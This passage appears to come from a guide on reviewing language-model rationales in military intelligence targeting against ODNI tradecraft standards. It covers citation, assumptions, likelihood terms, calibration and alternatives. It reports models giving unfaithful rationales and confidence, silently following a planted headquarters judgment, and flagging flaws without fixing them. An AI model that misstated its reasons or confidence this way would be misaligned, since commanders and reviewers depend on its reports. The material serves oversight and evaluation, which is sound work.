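An analyst who uses the model's answer in a paper may have to cite the model. ODNI issued rules for this on 2 December 2024 in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 (ICS 206-01), which gives detailed requirements under ICD 206 for public information, commercial information and intelligence derived from them. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a non-public standard from 2017 and covers both classification models, which sort items into categories, and generative AI. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, an ODNI adviser on open-source intelligence, said the aim is to let analysts cite an AI system's answers, inferences, judgments or scores "with the right specs underneath them".

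Published accounts differ on what those specifications are. According to Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail for a reader to evaluate what the tool contributed and how far to trust it, because a different model version, prompt or set of instructions can change the output. Zubic's blog post *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name, its version and settings, the origin of its training data, and measures of its performance.

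The generative AI example in Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* is much less detailed. It appears to come from the standard itself, and it consists of a platform's name and a prompt requesting a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. It omits the model version and how often the platform is wrong. Mason also quotes the standard's definition of a source descriptor, which concerns factors that affect quality or credibility. A name and a prompt only partly meet that definition.

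The prompt is still worth having. If headquarters had asked the model to "confirm that the building is a weapons store", a commander would learn more from that request than from most technical details.

Most of the file in the invented case is secret intelligence, so ICS 206-01 may not apply to it directly. Analysts could still follow its format. ICD 206 also tells agencies to report new types of source that do not fit the usual endnotes, so that ODNI can consider further guidance.

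Pangea Research compares a model with a human source, treating the model's training data as its access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known failures as its limitations. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a human source may have information about the building that nobody else has, while the model in the invented case has only the file and general material from its training. An endnote that credited the model with the report of crates would hide the report's real source.

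The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* is stricter. It describes AI tools as "not a valid academic source of evidence" and tells students to verify the output against credible sources and cite those. Analysts could combine the two approaches by citing the human source's report for the crates, the imagery for the trucks, and the model only for what it added, which here is the conclusion and the idea that the repair business is a cover.

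They should also keep the exchange. For sources that change or that the agency does not store systematically, ODNI requires a record for at least a year, and it lists a "chat session transcript" as one example. In 2015 the phrase probably meant a chat between people, but it fits a session with a language model equally well.

### What a descriptor for a model should contain

The factors in ICD 206 carry over to a model quite well, although some need translating:

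| Factor | Human source of the crate report | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Heard about the crates from someone else | The full prompt and all five items, including the headquarters note |
| Age | Report is three weeks old | Model version, date of the run, and date when its training data ends |
| Accuracy | Past record, if the report gives one | Error rate on similar questions, or a statement that nobody has measured it |
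| Possible bias | Motive for reporting | Any tested tendency to agree with views in its input |
| Denial and deception | Whether an adversary could have fed the source a story | Whether an adversary could have planted text in the file |
| Technical elements | How the report reached the agency | Settings, search software, and when the tool attaches citations |

Accuracy is the hardest entry to fill in. For a program that labels buildings in satellite images, testers can report precision, the share of buildings labelled as weapons stores that are weapons stores, and recall, the share of real weapons stores that the program finds. A language model answering varied questions has no single figure of this kind. Good scores on a developer's general tests are weak evidence that it can tell a weapons store from a repair workshop. To measure that, the staff would need past cases with known answers.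 If there are none, the staff should say so in the descriptor.

A descriptor for the invented case could be: "This answer comes from one run of Model A, March version, on five items, including a note in which headquarters calls the building a weapons store. Nobody has measured the model's accuracy on such questions or tested whether the note affected the answer." A commander could read that in a few seconds and would know what to ask next.

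The model can write the part of this text that lists the items in its input, and a reviewer can check that list. The tool's log is a better source for the model's version and settings, because the model may have no reliable information about either.

A model's opinion of its own reliability should not go into the descriptor. The descriptor for a human source has to come from the source report, and a source's assurance that he is trustworthy would not be enough to establish that he is. A model usually has no record of how its earlier answers turned out. The Naval Postgraduate School tells students that these tools cannot "know" whether their outputs are true.

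That may be too sweeping, since a model's ratings of its own answers could track its errors. Someone would have to compare many such ratings with the correct answers to find out, and the descriptor could then include the result. A general warning that language models make mistakes doesn't help, because it applies equally to every answer the model gives.

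## Separating reported information, assumptions and judgments

A model can cite and describe its sources properly without making clear which claims came from the sources and which the model added. ODNI addresses this problem in tradecraft standard 3, which requires a clear distinction between statements that convey "underlying intelligence information" and those that convey assumptions or judgments.

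### What the standard requires

The directive defines an assumption as a supposition behind an argument. Assumptions affect how analysts interpret their information, and judgments are the conclusions they reach. ODNI doesn't define "underlying intelligence information", but it most naturally means whatever a source reported or a sensor recorded, whether or not it is true. For example, "A source reported crates at the building" is still information even if the source was lying.

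The standard also imposes three duties:

- Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument, meaning that the argument fails without it, or when it bridges a key gap in the information.
- They should explain what follows for the judgment if an assumption proves wrong.
- They should, "as appropriate", identify indicators, which are developments that would alter the judgment if someone detected them.

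Analysts therefore don't have to list every assumption. This is sensible because even a simple argument about the building assumes that the imagery shows the right address and that the registry is genuine. But the author has to decide which assumptions are important, and a model could list several harmless ones and omit the linchpin.

### McMahon's criteria for an AI tool

McMahon turned the standard into criteria for an AI tool. The tool must cite its source documents so that an analyst can check them and recreate the finding. It must show which words come directly from a source, and it must be able to report facts without adding descriptive words that imply a meaning the source didn't give.

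He illustrates this with a hypothetical espionage case. A surveillance team reports that the subject drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street, and stopped at the side of the road. A tool might summarise this as the subject driving "evasively", which replaces three observations with an interpretation. The driver could have been lost or drunk, but an analyst who sees only the summary has no reason to consider either possibility.

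McMahon does allow characterisation if the tool separates it from the facts and explains it. The tool could list the three observations, say that they may indicate counter-surveillance, and cite a source on what counter-surveillance looks like. The analyst can then decide whether that source is reliable and fits the case.

The tool's assumptions must also be consistent with one another and change when new information contradicts them. If a later report showed that someone else was driving the car, the tool should revise what it had said about the subject. The tool must also use the format the analyst requested, and its judgment must be plausible and fit the evidence and assumptions. The tool could meet all these criteria and still give an unfaithful rationale.

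McMahon also leaves out the requirements to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong and to identify indicators, so that he can concentrate on the main elements of the standard. A reviewer in targeting should put them back, because a commander needs to know what a strike would hit if the assumption were wrong. McMahon chose the standard partly because it suits basic testing with a simple AI tool and a sample data set. He recommends such an experiment but gives no results.

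### Labelling the invented rationale

A reviewer can apply the standard to a model's answer in three steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims and, with the file open, label each one as information, assumption or judgment.
2. Find what connects the information to the judgment.
3. Write down any connection that the answer leaves unstated.

Splitting comes first because one sentence can contain more than one kind of claim. For the invented case, the labels might look like this:

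| Words in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The building is very likely a weapons store" | Judgment | It is the conclusion |
| "Imagery shows covered trucks … at night" | Information | It matches the imagery in the file |
| "arriving" | Assumption | The file places trucks at the building, but they may have been parked there or leaving |
| "a source reports crates" | Information | It matches the report, though it omits the report's age and second-hand origin |
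| "being unloaded" | Assumption, wrongly attributed to the source | The source reported only that there were crates |
| "The registered repair business" | Information | It matches the registry entry |
| "is a cover" | Assumption written as fact | Nothing in the file supports it |

The last row is the most obvious failure. "We assume that the repair business is a cover" would at least have separated the assumption from the information, although the reader would still want to know the reason for the assumption. The claim might also be a second judgment that the model drew from the first, reasoning that if the building is a weapons store, the repair business must be a cover. In that case the claim can't support the first judgment, because it depends on that judgment.

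The other two steps deal with what the answer doesn't mention. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives an example of an argument with a missing premise: the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The missing premise, which nobody needs stated, is that you should take an umbrella if it is going to rain.

The missing premise about the building is much less safe to assume. The trucks and crates are evidence of a weapons store only if they held weapons, and nothing in the file shows what was in them. The answer also treats the trucks and crates as part of one operation, although the crate report is three weeks old and the imagery is recent.

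The reviewer can find the linchpin by supposing that each assumption is false and seeing what remains of the argument. If the crates and trucks held gearboxes, they would fit a repair workshop better than a weapons store, and the answer offers no other evidence for its conclusion. If the repair business were genuine, the argument would lose less, since a working garage can also store weapons. So the model stated the less important assumption and left out the one its argument depends on.

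A version that met the standard could read: "Recent imagery shows covered trucks at the building at night, and three weeks ago a human source reported second-hand that there were crates there. The official registry lists a repair business at the address, and in an intercepted call someone orders brake parts. We assume the trucks and crates contained weapons, although no report describes their contents. On that basis we judge the building is a weapons store. If the assumption is wrong, the same evidence fits a repair workshop. Customers' cars coming and going by day would count against our judgment." This is longer and less persuasive than the original but more useful to a commander. It includes no term for likelihood, which would need its own justification.

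The headquarters note needs care because it is a judgment that the model received as part of its input. "Headquarters has assessed that the building is a weapons store" accurately reports what headquarters thinks, but "The building is a known weapons store" would present the same judgment as an established fact. A reviewer should trace any phrase like the second back to whoever first made the claim.

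Labelling works well for finding missing steps, such as the contents of the crates. It can't show whether the note influenced the answer, because the model never mentions the note. Finding that out takes an intervention test. Labelling also can't show whether the model used the unstated premise. The reviewer has shown that the argument needs the premise, but the premise may have played no part in producing the answer, particularly if the note had already determined the answer.

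### How well models keep the three apart

Models' summaries sometimes turn a person's opinion into a fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three tools on up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. Of 40 answers, 12 contained something the documents did not support. In most of these errors, the tools added confident descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or dropped the attribution from a claim, rather than inventing names or numbers. Without its attribution, a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about TikTok's dangers.

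Even some of the hedges were unhelpful. A tool might write that something "is seen as" a threat without saying by whom. The 30 per cent rate is only a rough guide, because one person did all the annotation, on one subject, using tools from the summer of 2025. The kinds of error are more informative, and a reviewer should look for them in a rationale.

A much larger study, published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found lower rates. Journalists rated about 2,700 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants and found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in 6 per cent of them. In one answer, Microsoft's Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership gives the best security guarantees in modern history, when a politician had expressed that opinion in an interview.

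The journalists also checked for added opinion or characterisation in 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' own content, and found significant cases in 6 per cent. Perplexity, for example, wrote that President Trump had calculated tariffs with a "politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither cited source. Calling a registered business "a cover" also adds a motive that the source did not report.

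The share of answers that presented opinion as fact ranged from 1 per cent at one broadcaster to 17 per cent at another. Some of that spread may exist because some journalists applied the criteria more strictly than others, and two military reviewers could differ in the same way. The assistants are also more than a year old. A newer study, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), reaches a more favourable conclusion.

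That newer study's methods also suggest how far a model can help with the labelling. GPT-5.5 split news summaries into sentences and marked each as supported by the source article, contradicted by it, or unverifiable. Its marks matched human labels on 94 per cent of 880 sentences. On a smaller sample, two people working separately agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time.

The same check would work on a rationale, but "unverifiable" could cover an assumption, a judgment or a mistake, and someone has to separate them. Some sentences are hard to classify even with these simpler labels. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists several kinds of ambiguous case, including summaries that infer a cause the source does not state or merge separate events into one, as the answer about the building may do with the trucks and crates.

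Models can also help to find unstated assumptions. According to *GroundWork* (2026), they can sort an argument into its claims, its evidence and the warrants that connect the two, and can reconstruct parts that the writer left implicit, though people still need to inspect and correct the result. *HiddenLens* (2026), which concerns software requirements, has a useful prompt that tells a model to state each hidden assumption, the risk if it is wrong, and a question for the analyst. For the building, the assumption would be that the crates held weapons, the risk would be that a strike destroys a workshop, and the question would be "Has anyone seen inside the crates?"

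Models seem much less reliable at stating the assumptions behind their own work without being asked. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from past records, and to explain their approach. In one task, a child-welfare hotline needs to know which children would be at risk if it did not intervene. The records can be misleading because some of the children received services that may have lowered their risk.

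One remedy is to build the prediction only from cases where the hotline did not intervene. This assumes that the recorded details capture everything that affected both the hotline's decision and the child's risk. If staff also acted on something they heard in a caller's voice and never wrote down, the predictions could be wrong.

For this task and two others, on healthcare and employment, Zhang and Coston tried a prompt that prescribed the remedy without giving the assumptions behind it. When the models applied the remedy correctly, the six older ones named at least one necessary assumption in 2.4 per cent of responses, and the five newest in 21.1 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 29 of its 30 responses on child welfare, so a current model can do this consistently in at least one setting. But statistical assumptions have standard names and appear in textbooks, so they may be easier for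 a model to name than an assumption about the contents of some crates.

### Whether a prompt for labels improves the reasoning

An analyst can ask the model to separate them, as McMahon does in a sample prompt: "distinguish between information in the library, your assumptions, and your judgment(s)". A current model would probably respond with three headings, but it might put a judgment such as "the repair business is a cover" under information, so the reviewer should label the claims before looking at the model's labels.

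Zhang and Coston provide some indirect evidence on whether such a prompt would also improve the judgment. When their prompt gave only general background, none of the older models' child-welfare programs dealt with the misleading records, and 23 per cent of the newest models' programs did. When the researchers added a plain description of how the hotline's decisions affect outcomes and when it would use the predictions, the figures rose to 51 per cent for the older models and 100 per cent for the newest. The wording of a prompt can therefore change a model's work as well as its explanation.

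But the improved prompt gave the models information about the problem, while a request for three labels adds nothing about the building. A closer equivalent would be to add "No item in the file says what the crates contain", but a reviewer can do that only after noticing that this information is missing.

A model can also acknowledge a weakness without fixing it. When given only general background, the newest models mentioned the problem with the records but failed to fix it in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses. In 63 of those 86, the model warned that its program did not predict what would happen without intervention. The warning helps the reader but does not improve the program. Similarly, a model could write "We assume that the crates held weapons" and then give the same judgment it would have given without stating the assumption.

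Zhang and Coston could see this because they could compare the explanation with the program. The answer about the building comes with no such program, so a staff would have to compare the model's judgments with and without the request for labels. It could run past cases with known answers several times each way and count how often the model was right. The request should ask for the judgment last, so that the labelled claims can influence it. If accuracy does not change, the labels may still be worth keeping because they make an answer quicker to check.

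## Checking stated likelihood and confidence

Even a rationale that separates information, assumptions and judgments may not justify "very likely". Tradecraft standard 2, on likelihood and confidence, covers such terms.

### Likelihood

ODNI divides likelihood into seven bands and gives two terms for each:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
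| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so 80 per cent counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

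A reviewer can check a model's vocabulary against this table in seconds. "Possible", "may" and "could" are not in it, and the reviewer should ask the model to replace them. "The building may contain weapons" would be true whether or not anyone found weapons inside. Under tradecraft standard 8, on accuracy, judgments should be clear enough to check later.

The idea of tying words to numbers goes back to Sherman Kent of the CIA. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

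Kent drew up a chart of eleven terms, then cut it to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12 percentage points. Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought such precision was bogus. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other terms. Kent's efforts to quantify judgments did not prevail, according to a later introduction to his essay, but ODNI's table now makes a version of his idea compulsory.

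### Confidence

Suppose two analysts each judge that a building is "likely" to be a weapons store. One has a dozen recent first-hand reports, most of which point the same way, while the other has a single old report. They agree on likelihood, but the second analyst should have less confidence, because one new report could easily change the second analyst's judgment.

ODNI says confidence may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It gives "high confidence" as an example of a level but does not define the levels, so a reviewer has no table to check a stated level against and must look at the reasons for it.

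A product must not put a confidence level and a term for likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the building is very likely a weapons store" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader might read it as near certainty. Two sentences would be clearer: "The building is very likely a weapons store. We have low confidence in this judgment because no report describes what the crates or trucks contained."

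The second sentence also gives a cause of uncertainty, which the standard requires. Causes can include the type, age and amount of information, gaps in knowledge, and the nature of the issue. Analysts should explain how these affect the judgment and, where appropriate, name indicators that would make it more or less certain, such as a photograph of an open crate. The model's answer about the building gives no causes or indicators, so it fails this part of the standard whatever the right probability is.

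### Stated probability, agreement and accuracy

Three quantities are easy to confuse when a model says "very likely":

- the probability it states, here 80 to 95 per cent;
- the share of repeated runs in which it gives the same answer;
- the share of its "very likely" judgments that prove true.

Suppose a staff puts the building question to the model 20 times and it answers "weapons store" 19 times. Those 19 runs show only that the model's answer is stable, and they don't justify reporting 95 per cent certainty. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that repeating a prompt measures a model's self-confidence, and that a model can be confidently wrong. If the headquarters note determines the answer, it will probably do so in nearly every run.

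A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 80 to 95 per cent of the judgments it calls "very likely" should therefore prove true. To measure this, a staff needs a record of past judgments with known outcomes. A single judgment that a building is a weapons store can't show whether the model is calibrated, because that judgment can only be right or wrong.

### A worked example

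Suppose a staff has 40 past judgments that the model called "very likely", and 26 of them proved true. That is 65 per cent, which is in the "likely" band.

The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities fall from what happened. For each judgment, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the judgment proved true or 0 if it proved false, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. If "very likely" means 0.875, the middle of its band, each true judgment adds 0.0156 and each false one adds 0.7656:

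(26 × 0.0156 + 14 × 0.7656) ÷ 40 = 0.278

Other numbers would have scored as follows on the same 40 judgments:

| Probability stated every time | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.875, the middle of "very likely" | 0.278 |
| 0.80, the bottom of "very likely" | 0.250 |
| 0.65, the share that proved true | 0.228 |
| 0.50, an even chance | 0.250 |

The model would have done better by assigning every case an even chance. Even under the interpretation of "very likely" most favorable to the model, it would only have done equally well.

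With only 40 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 50 to 78 per cent. All of it lies below 80 per cent, which is good evidence that "very likely" is too strong for this model. If 80 per cent of such judgments came true, a set of 40 would contain 26 or fewer true ones only about 2 per cent of the time. But the interval also reaches into the "roughly even chance" band, so the record does not firmly establish that "likely" is the right term. With a shorter record, such as 7 true judgments out of 10, the interval would run from about 40 to 89 per cent, and "very likely" might be right.

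These calculations treat the 40 cases as independent. If 15 of them came from one street and relied on one informant, the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. The score of 0.228 is also slightly optimistic, because 0.65 is the number that best fits these cases. The staff should test 0.65 on new cases.

Changing the stated probability to 0.65 would make it match the share of judgments that were true, but it would not help readers tell the 26 true judgments from the 14 false ones, since all 40 would still carry the same number. Separating them would require a different term for the weaker cases.

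Establishing what counts as "proved true" may be harder than the arithmetic. If headquarters decides whether each building was a weapons store, and the model tends to follow headquarters, the model's record will look excellent but be poor evidence of its accuracy. The outcomes need to come from an independent source, such as a search of the building. Searched buildings may differ from unsearched ones, so the staff should record how it learned each outcome.

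### How models use words for probability

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that several models assigned to 17 words and phrases with those from a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed from the people on 11 of the 17, and GPT-4 on 12. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 percentage points away from the human median. There was no measurable difference for "almost certain" and "highly likely".

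In another test, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to choose a word for the chance that the next one would fall within a given range. GPT-4 did better than random choice but was far from consistent, and sometimes chose the same word when the odds changed. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article on this line of research, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80 per cent while a reader takes it to mean about 65. ODNI's band for "likely" is wide enough to include both numbers, though a commander might well act differently at 65 per cent than at 80.

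Those tests used models that are now old. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of likelihood. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but usually gave them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent and people at 37.

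Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. The leading models usually returned a number close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance. The models were given no table of definitions. A targeting tool can include ODNI's table in every prompt, which should remove much of the disagreement about what the words mean, but it would not make the model any better at judging when "very likely" is the right term for a building.

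Models also have to interpret other people's hedges. According to Petridis and colleagues, *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression of uncertainty when it accompanies a statement they already treat as true, and that they do this much more than people do. Suppose the file included a report that it was "possible" the crates held weapons. A model that already treated the headquarters note as true might interpret this as stronger support than the source intended.

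Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at whether the words a model uses to hedge track how often it is right. They scored the hedges in answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 using the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its hedges did worse than chance.

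So the words carried some information, but they did not reliably match the probabilities a human reader would attach to them. Duan and colleagues then worked out new numbers for each expression from how often answers using it were correct. A staff with enough past cases could do the same and tell commanders how often this model has been right when it said "very likely". The staff would need dozens of cases for each term and would have to start again when the supplier changed the model.

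### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

In research on models, "confidence" usually means the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. This is closer to what ODNI calls likelihood than to what it calls confidence, so the results below provide little information about how well a model can assess the strength of its evidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions were unanswerable without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Guessing among the four options and stating 25 per cent each time would score about 0.188, and five of the 15 models did worse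 than that. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The range matters more for a reviewer than the best result, because a headquarters may be using one of the weaker models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent release, did worse than models from the previous generation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use the Brier score to rank calibration, but the score also improves when a model is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had one of the two best scores even though it understated its accuracy in all four categories of question.

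Newer models still have this problem. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent. Anthropic's Fable 5 also got 97 per cent right but stated an average confidence of only 89. A commander who saw "98" from either of the first two would have no way to tell which model's confidence was justified. Gemini did worse on the easier questions than on the harder ones, so a quirk of the test may explain part of its result.

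Sánchez also had six models answer 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, which is closer to intelligence work. When he mixed irrelevant documents in with the relevant ones, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. He reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez is the study's only author and works for a company, and an audit of the study's grading method found that several conclusions depended on it. Still, a staff shouldn't assume that a model tested on five tidy items will be equally well calibrated on a database of thousands.

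Small models, which a unit might run on its own hardware, need particular care. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in tests, models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) gave near-maximum confidence in over 90 per cent of cases, whether or not they were correct. A commander could not use that confidence to judge whether an answer was right.

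### The record of human analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned them numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. Experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened.

The forecasts were on the right side of an even chance 94 per cent of the time, and their Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes break this score into three parts. The first is the variance in the outcomes, which depends on how common the forecast events were. The second, discrimination, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, and lowers the score. The third, miscalibration, raises it. The same breakdown works for the invented record:

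| | Variance in outcomes | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | 0.240 | 0.182 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| Invented model, 40 "very likely" judgments | 0.228 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.278 |

The model scored zero for discrimination partly because the record contains only judgments that use the same term. A full record would also include the buildings the model called "unlikely". The analysts also erred in the opposite direction from the model, tending to be underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found very good calibration and, again, underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words.

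The 2014 result looks slightly better than it is. Mandel and Barnes left out of the main analysis the forecasts with numbers whose outcomes were ambiguous, about 20 per cent of the total with numbers. Giving those cases partial scores raises the Brier score to 0.090. They also left out forecasts with words such as "could", which were too vague for a number, and counting those as even chances gives 0.097.

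The analysts' score of 0.074 and the 0.103 of the best models in *ConfidenceBench* don't show that analysts beat models, because the questions were completely different and the score depends heavily on how hard they are. The Canadian study also excluded explanatory judgments and examined only forecasts, whereas the use of a building is a question about the present. A fair comparison would give analysts and the model the same past files on buildings.

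Mandel and Barnes also tested making every probability more extreme, a correction that reduced the average deviation from perfect calibration from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The invented model would need the opposite correction, from "very likely" to "likely". They warn against basing such a correction on a small set of forecasts or applying one organisation's correction to another. They add that readers may already be adjusting for a known bias, so that it would be corrected twice. A staff that changes a model's terms should therefore tell the commander.

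### Reasons given for confidence

Suppose the model adds, "We have high confidence in this judgment because the imagery is recent and the human source is credible." The stated reason for the confidence level is unfaithful if the quality of the source had no effect on that level.

A reviewer can check this by giving the crate report a less credible source and rerunning the question, as in the earlier test of source quality. If the model still writes "high confidence" and merely drops the words about credibility, the source's quality probably had little effect on the stated confidence. The reviewer can also give the model a file containing only the headquarters note, which should leave an analyst with very little confidence. If the model again writes "very likely" and "high confidence", it may simply be matching its confidence level to the likelihood.

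*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) gives reasons to expect such failures. It argues that stated confidence is just more generated text, and that models learn how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites 2026 research which found that models compute a confidence value while producing an answer and retrieve it when they state their confidence. That value may therefore have some connection to how the model reached the answer.

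But a model's stated confidence may not reflect the best information the model has. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about whether their answers are right, but that the confidence they state follows a separate, almost unrelated signal. A model could therefore contain good evidence that its answer about the building was shaky and still write "high confidence". Most users of commercial models can't check that evidence because they don't have access to the network's internal states.

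In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used prompts modelled on how people reflect on their own thinking to improve the match between models' hedges and the models' own uncertainty by up to 61 per cent. This match concerns only how strongly a model hedges, so a model's hedges could match its uncertainty perfectly and the reasons it gives for them could still be wrong.

Good calibration doesn't show that the reasons are true either. Suppose headquarters is right about 88 per cent of the buildings it calls weapons stores. A model that copied headquarters' notes and wrote "very likely" each time would be well calibrated, even if it cited imagery and human sources that played no part in its answers. If the unit moved to a new area and headquarters began guessing, the model would still write "very likely" and would no longer be well calibrated.

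The staff can check its existing record for this without rerunning anything. It should count how often the model disagreed with headquarters in past cases where headquarters had expressed a view that proved wrong. If the model never did, it may have been following the notes, although the same misleading evidence could have led both to the wrong view.

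## Checking the alternatives a rationale considers

A model that copies headquarters' view doesn't need to consider what else the building might be. Tradecraft standard 4 requires analysts to consider such alternatives, so a reviewer who suspects that a model started from its conclusion should look closely at how the model treats them.

### What the standard requires

ODNI defines analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses about past or possible future events. Products should identify and assess plausible alternatives, addressing such things as their assumptions, likelihood, or implications for US interests. They should also name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely.

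Under the directive, analyzing alternatives is particularly important when a major judgment is very uncertain or an unlikely event could have serious consequences. Both conditions apply to the building. Even if it is probably a weapons store, it could be a repair workshop, and a strike could then kill mechanics and customers.

McMahon sets three criteria for an AI tool. The alternative must be plausible. It must meet the same requirements as the main judgment, so the tool has to cite the evidence and state the assumptions behind it. The tool must also explain why the alternative was less persuasive, and whether the weakness lies in the evidence, the assumptions or the analysis. He again leaves out indicators, and he also leaves out US interests.

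The model's answer mentions one alternative, in the sentence "The registered repair business is a cover." A genuine repair business is plausible, so the answer meets the first criterion. It fails the other two because it gives no evidence or assumptions for the alternative and no reason for rejecting it. A better version would be: "The building may instead be a working repair shop, which would explain the registry entry and the order for brake parts. This assumes that the trucks and crates carried vehicle parts. We find it less persuasive because a repair shop has little need for covered trucks at night. Armed guards at the entrance would make it even less likely."

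A reader can check most of that against the file, except for "we find it less persuasive because", which is a claim about what influenced the model's judgment. That claim could be false even if the point about night deliveries is good.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

ODNI does not prescribe a method for weighing alternatives. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer described in a 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. It has eight steps:

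1. List all the possible hypotheses, making sure that no two can be true at once.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. In each cell, rate how consistent the item is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove the items that do not help to separate the hypotheses.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
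6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items turned out to mean something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Identify future observations that would support or undermine them.

The fourth step depends on the idea of diagnostic evidence, which is evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The telephone call is diagnostic because repair workshops order brake parts more often than weapons stores do. A photograph of a large door would not be diagnostic, because a workshop would have one as well as a weapons store. A rationale can cite several items like the photograph and look well supported, even though none of them favors its conclusion over the alternative.

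Suppose a reviewer fills in the matrix for the building. The trucks get −1 under "workshop", and the registry entry and the call each get −1 under "store". The crates seem consistent with both, so the reviewer removes them at step 4. The store scores −2 and the workshop −1, so the workshop ranks first. But crates may be far more common at weapons stores than at workshops, and counting only the evidence against each hypothesis leaves that out.

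### Tests of the method with people

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, ran an experiment with 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH in a half-day session and then use it. All 50 had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. The task therefore had a correct answer, the tribe with a 46 per cent probability.

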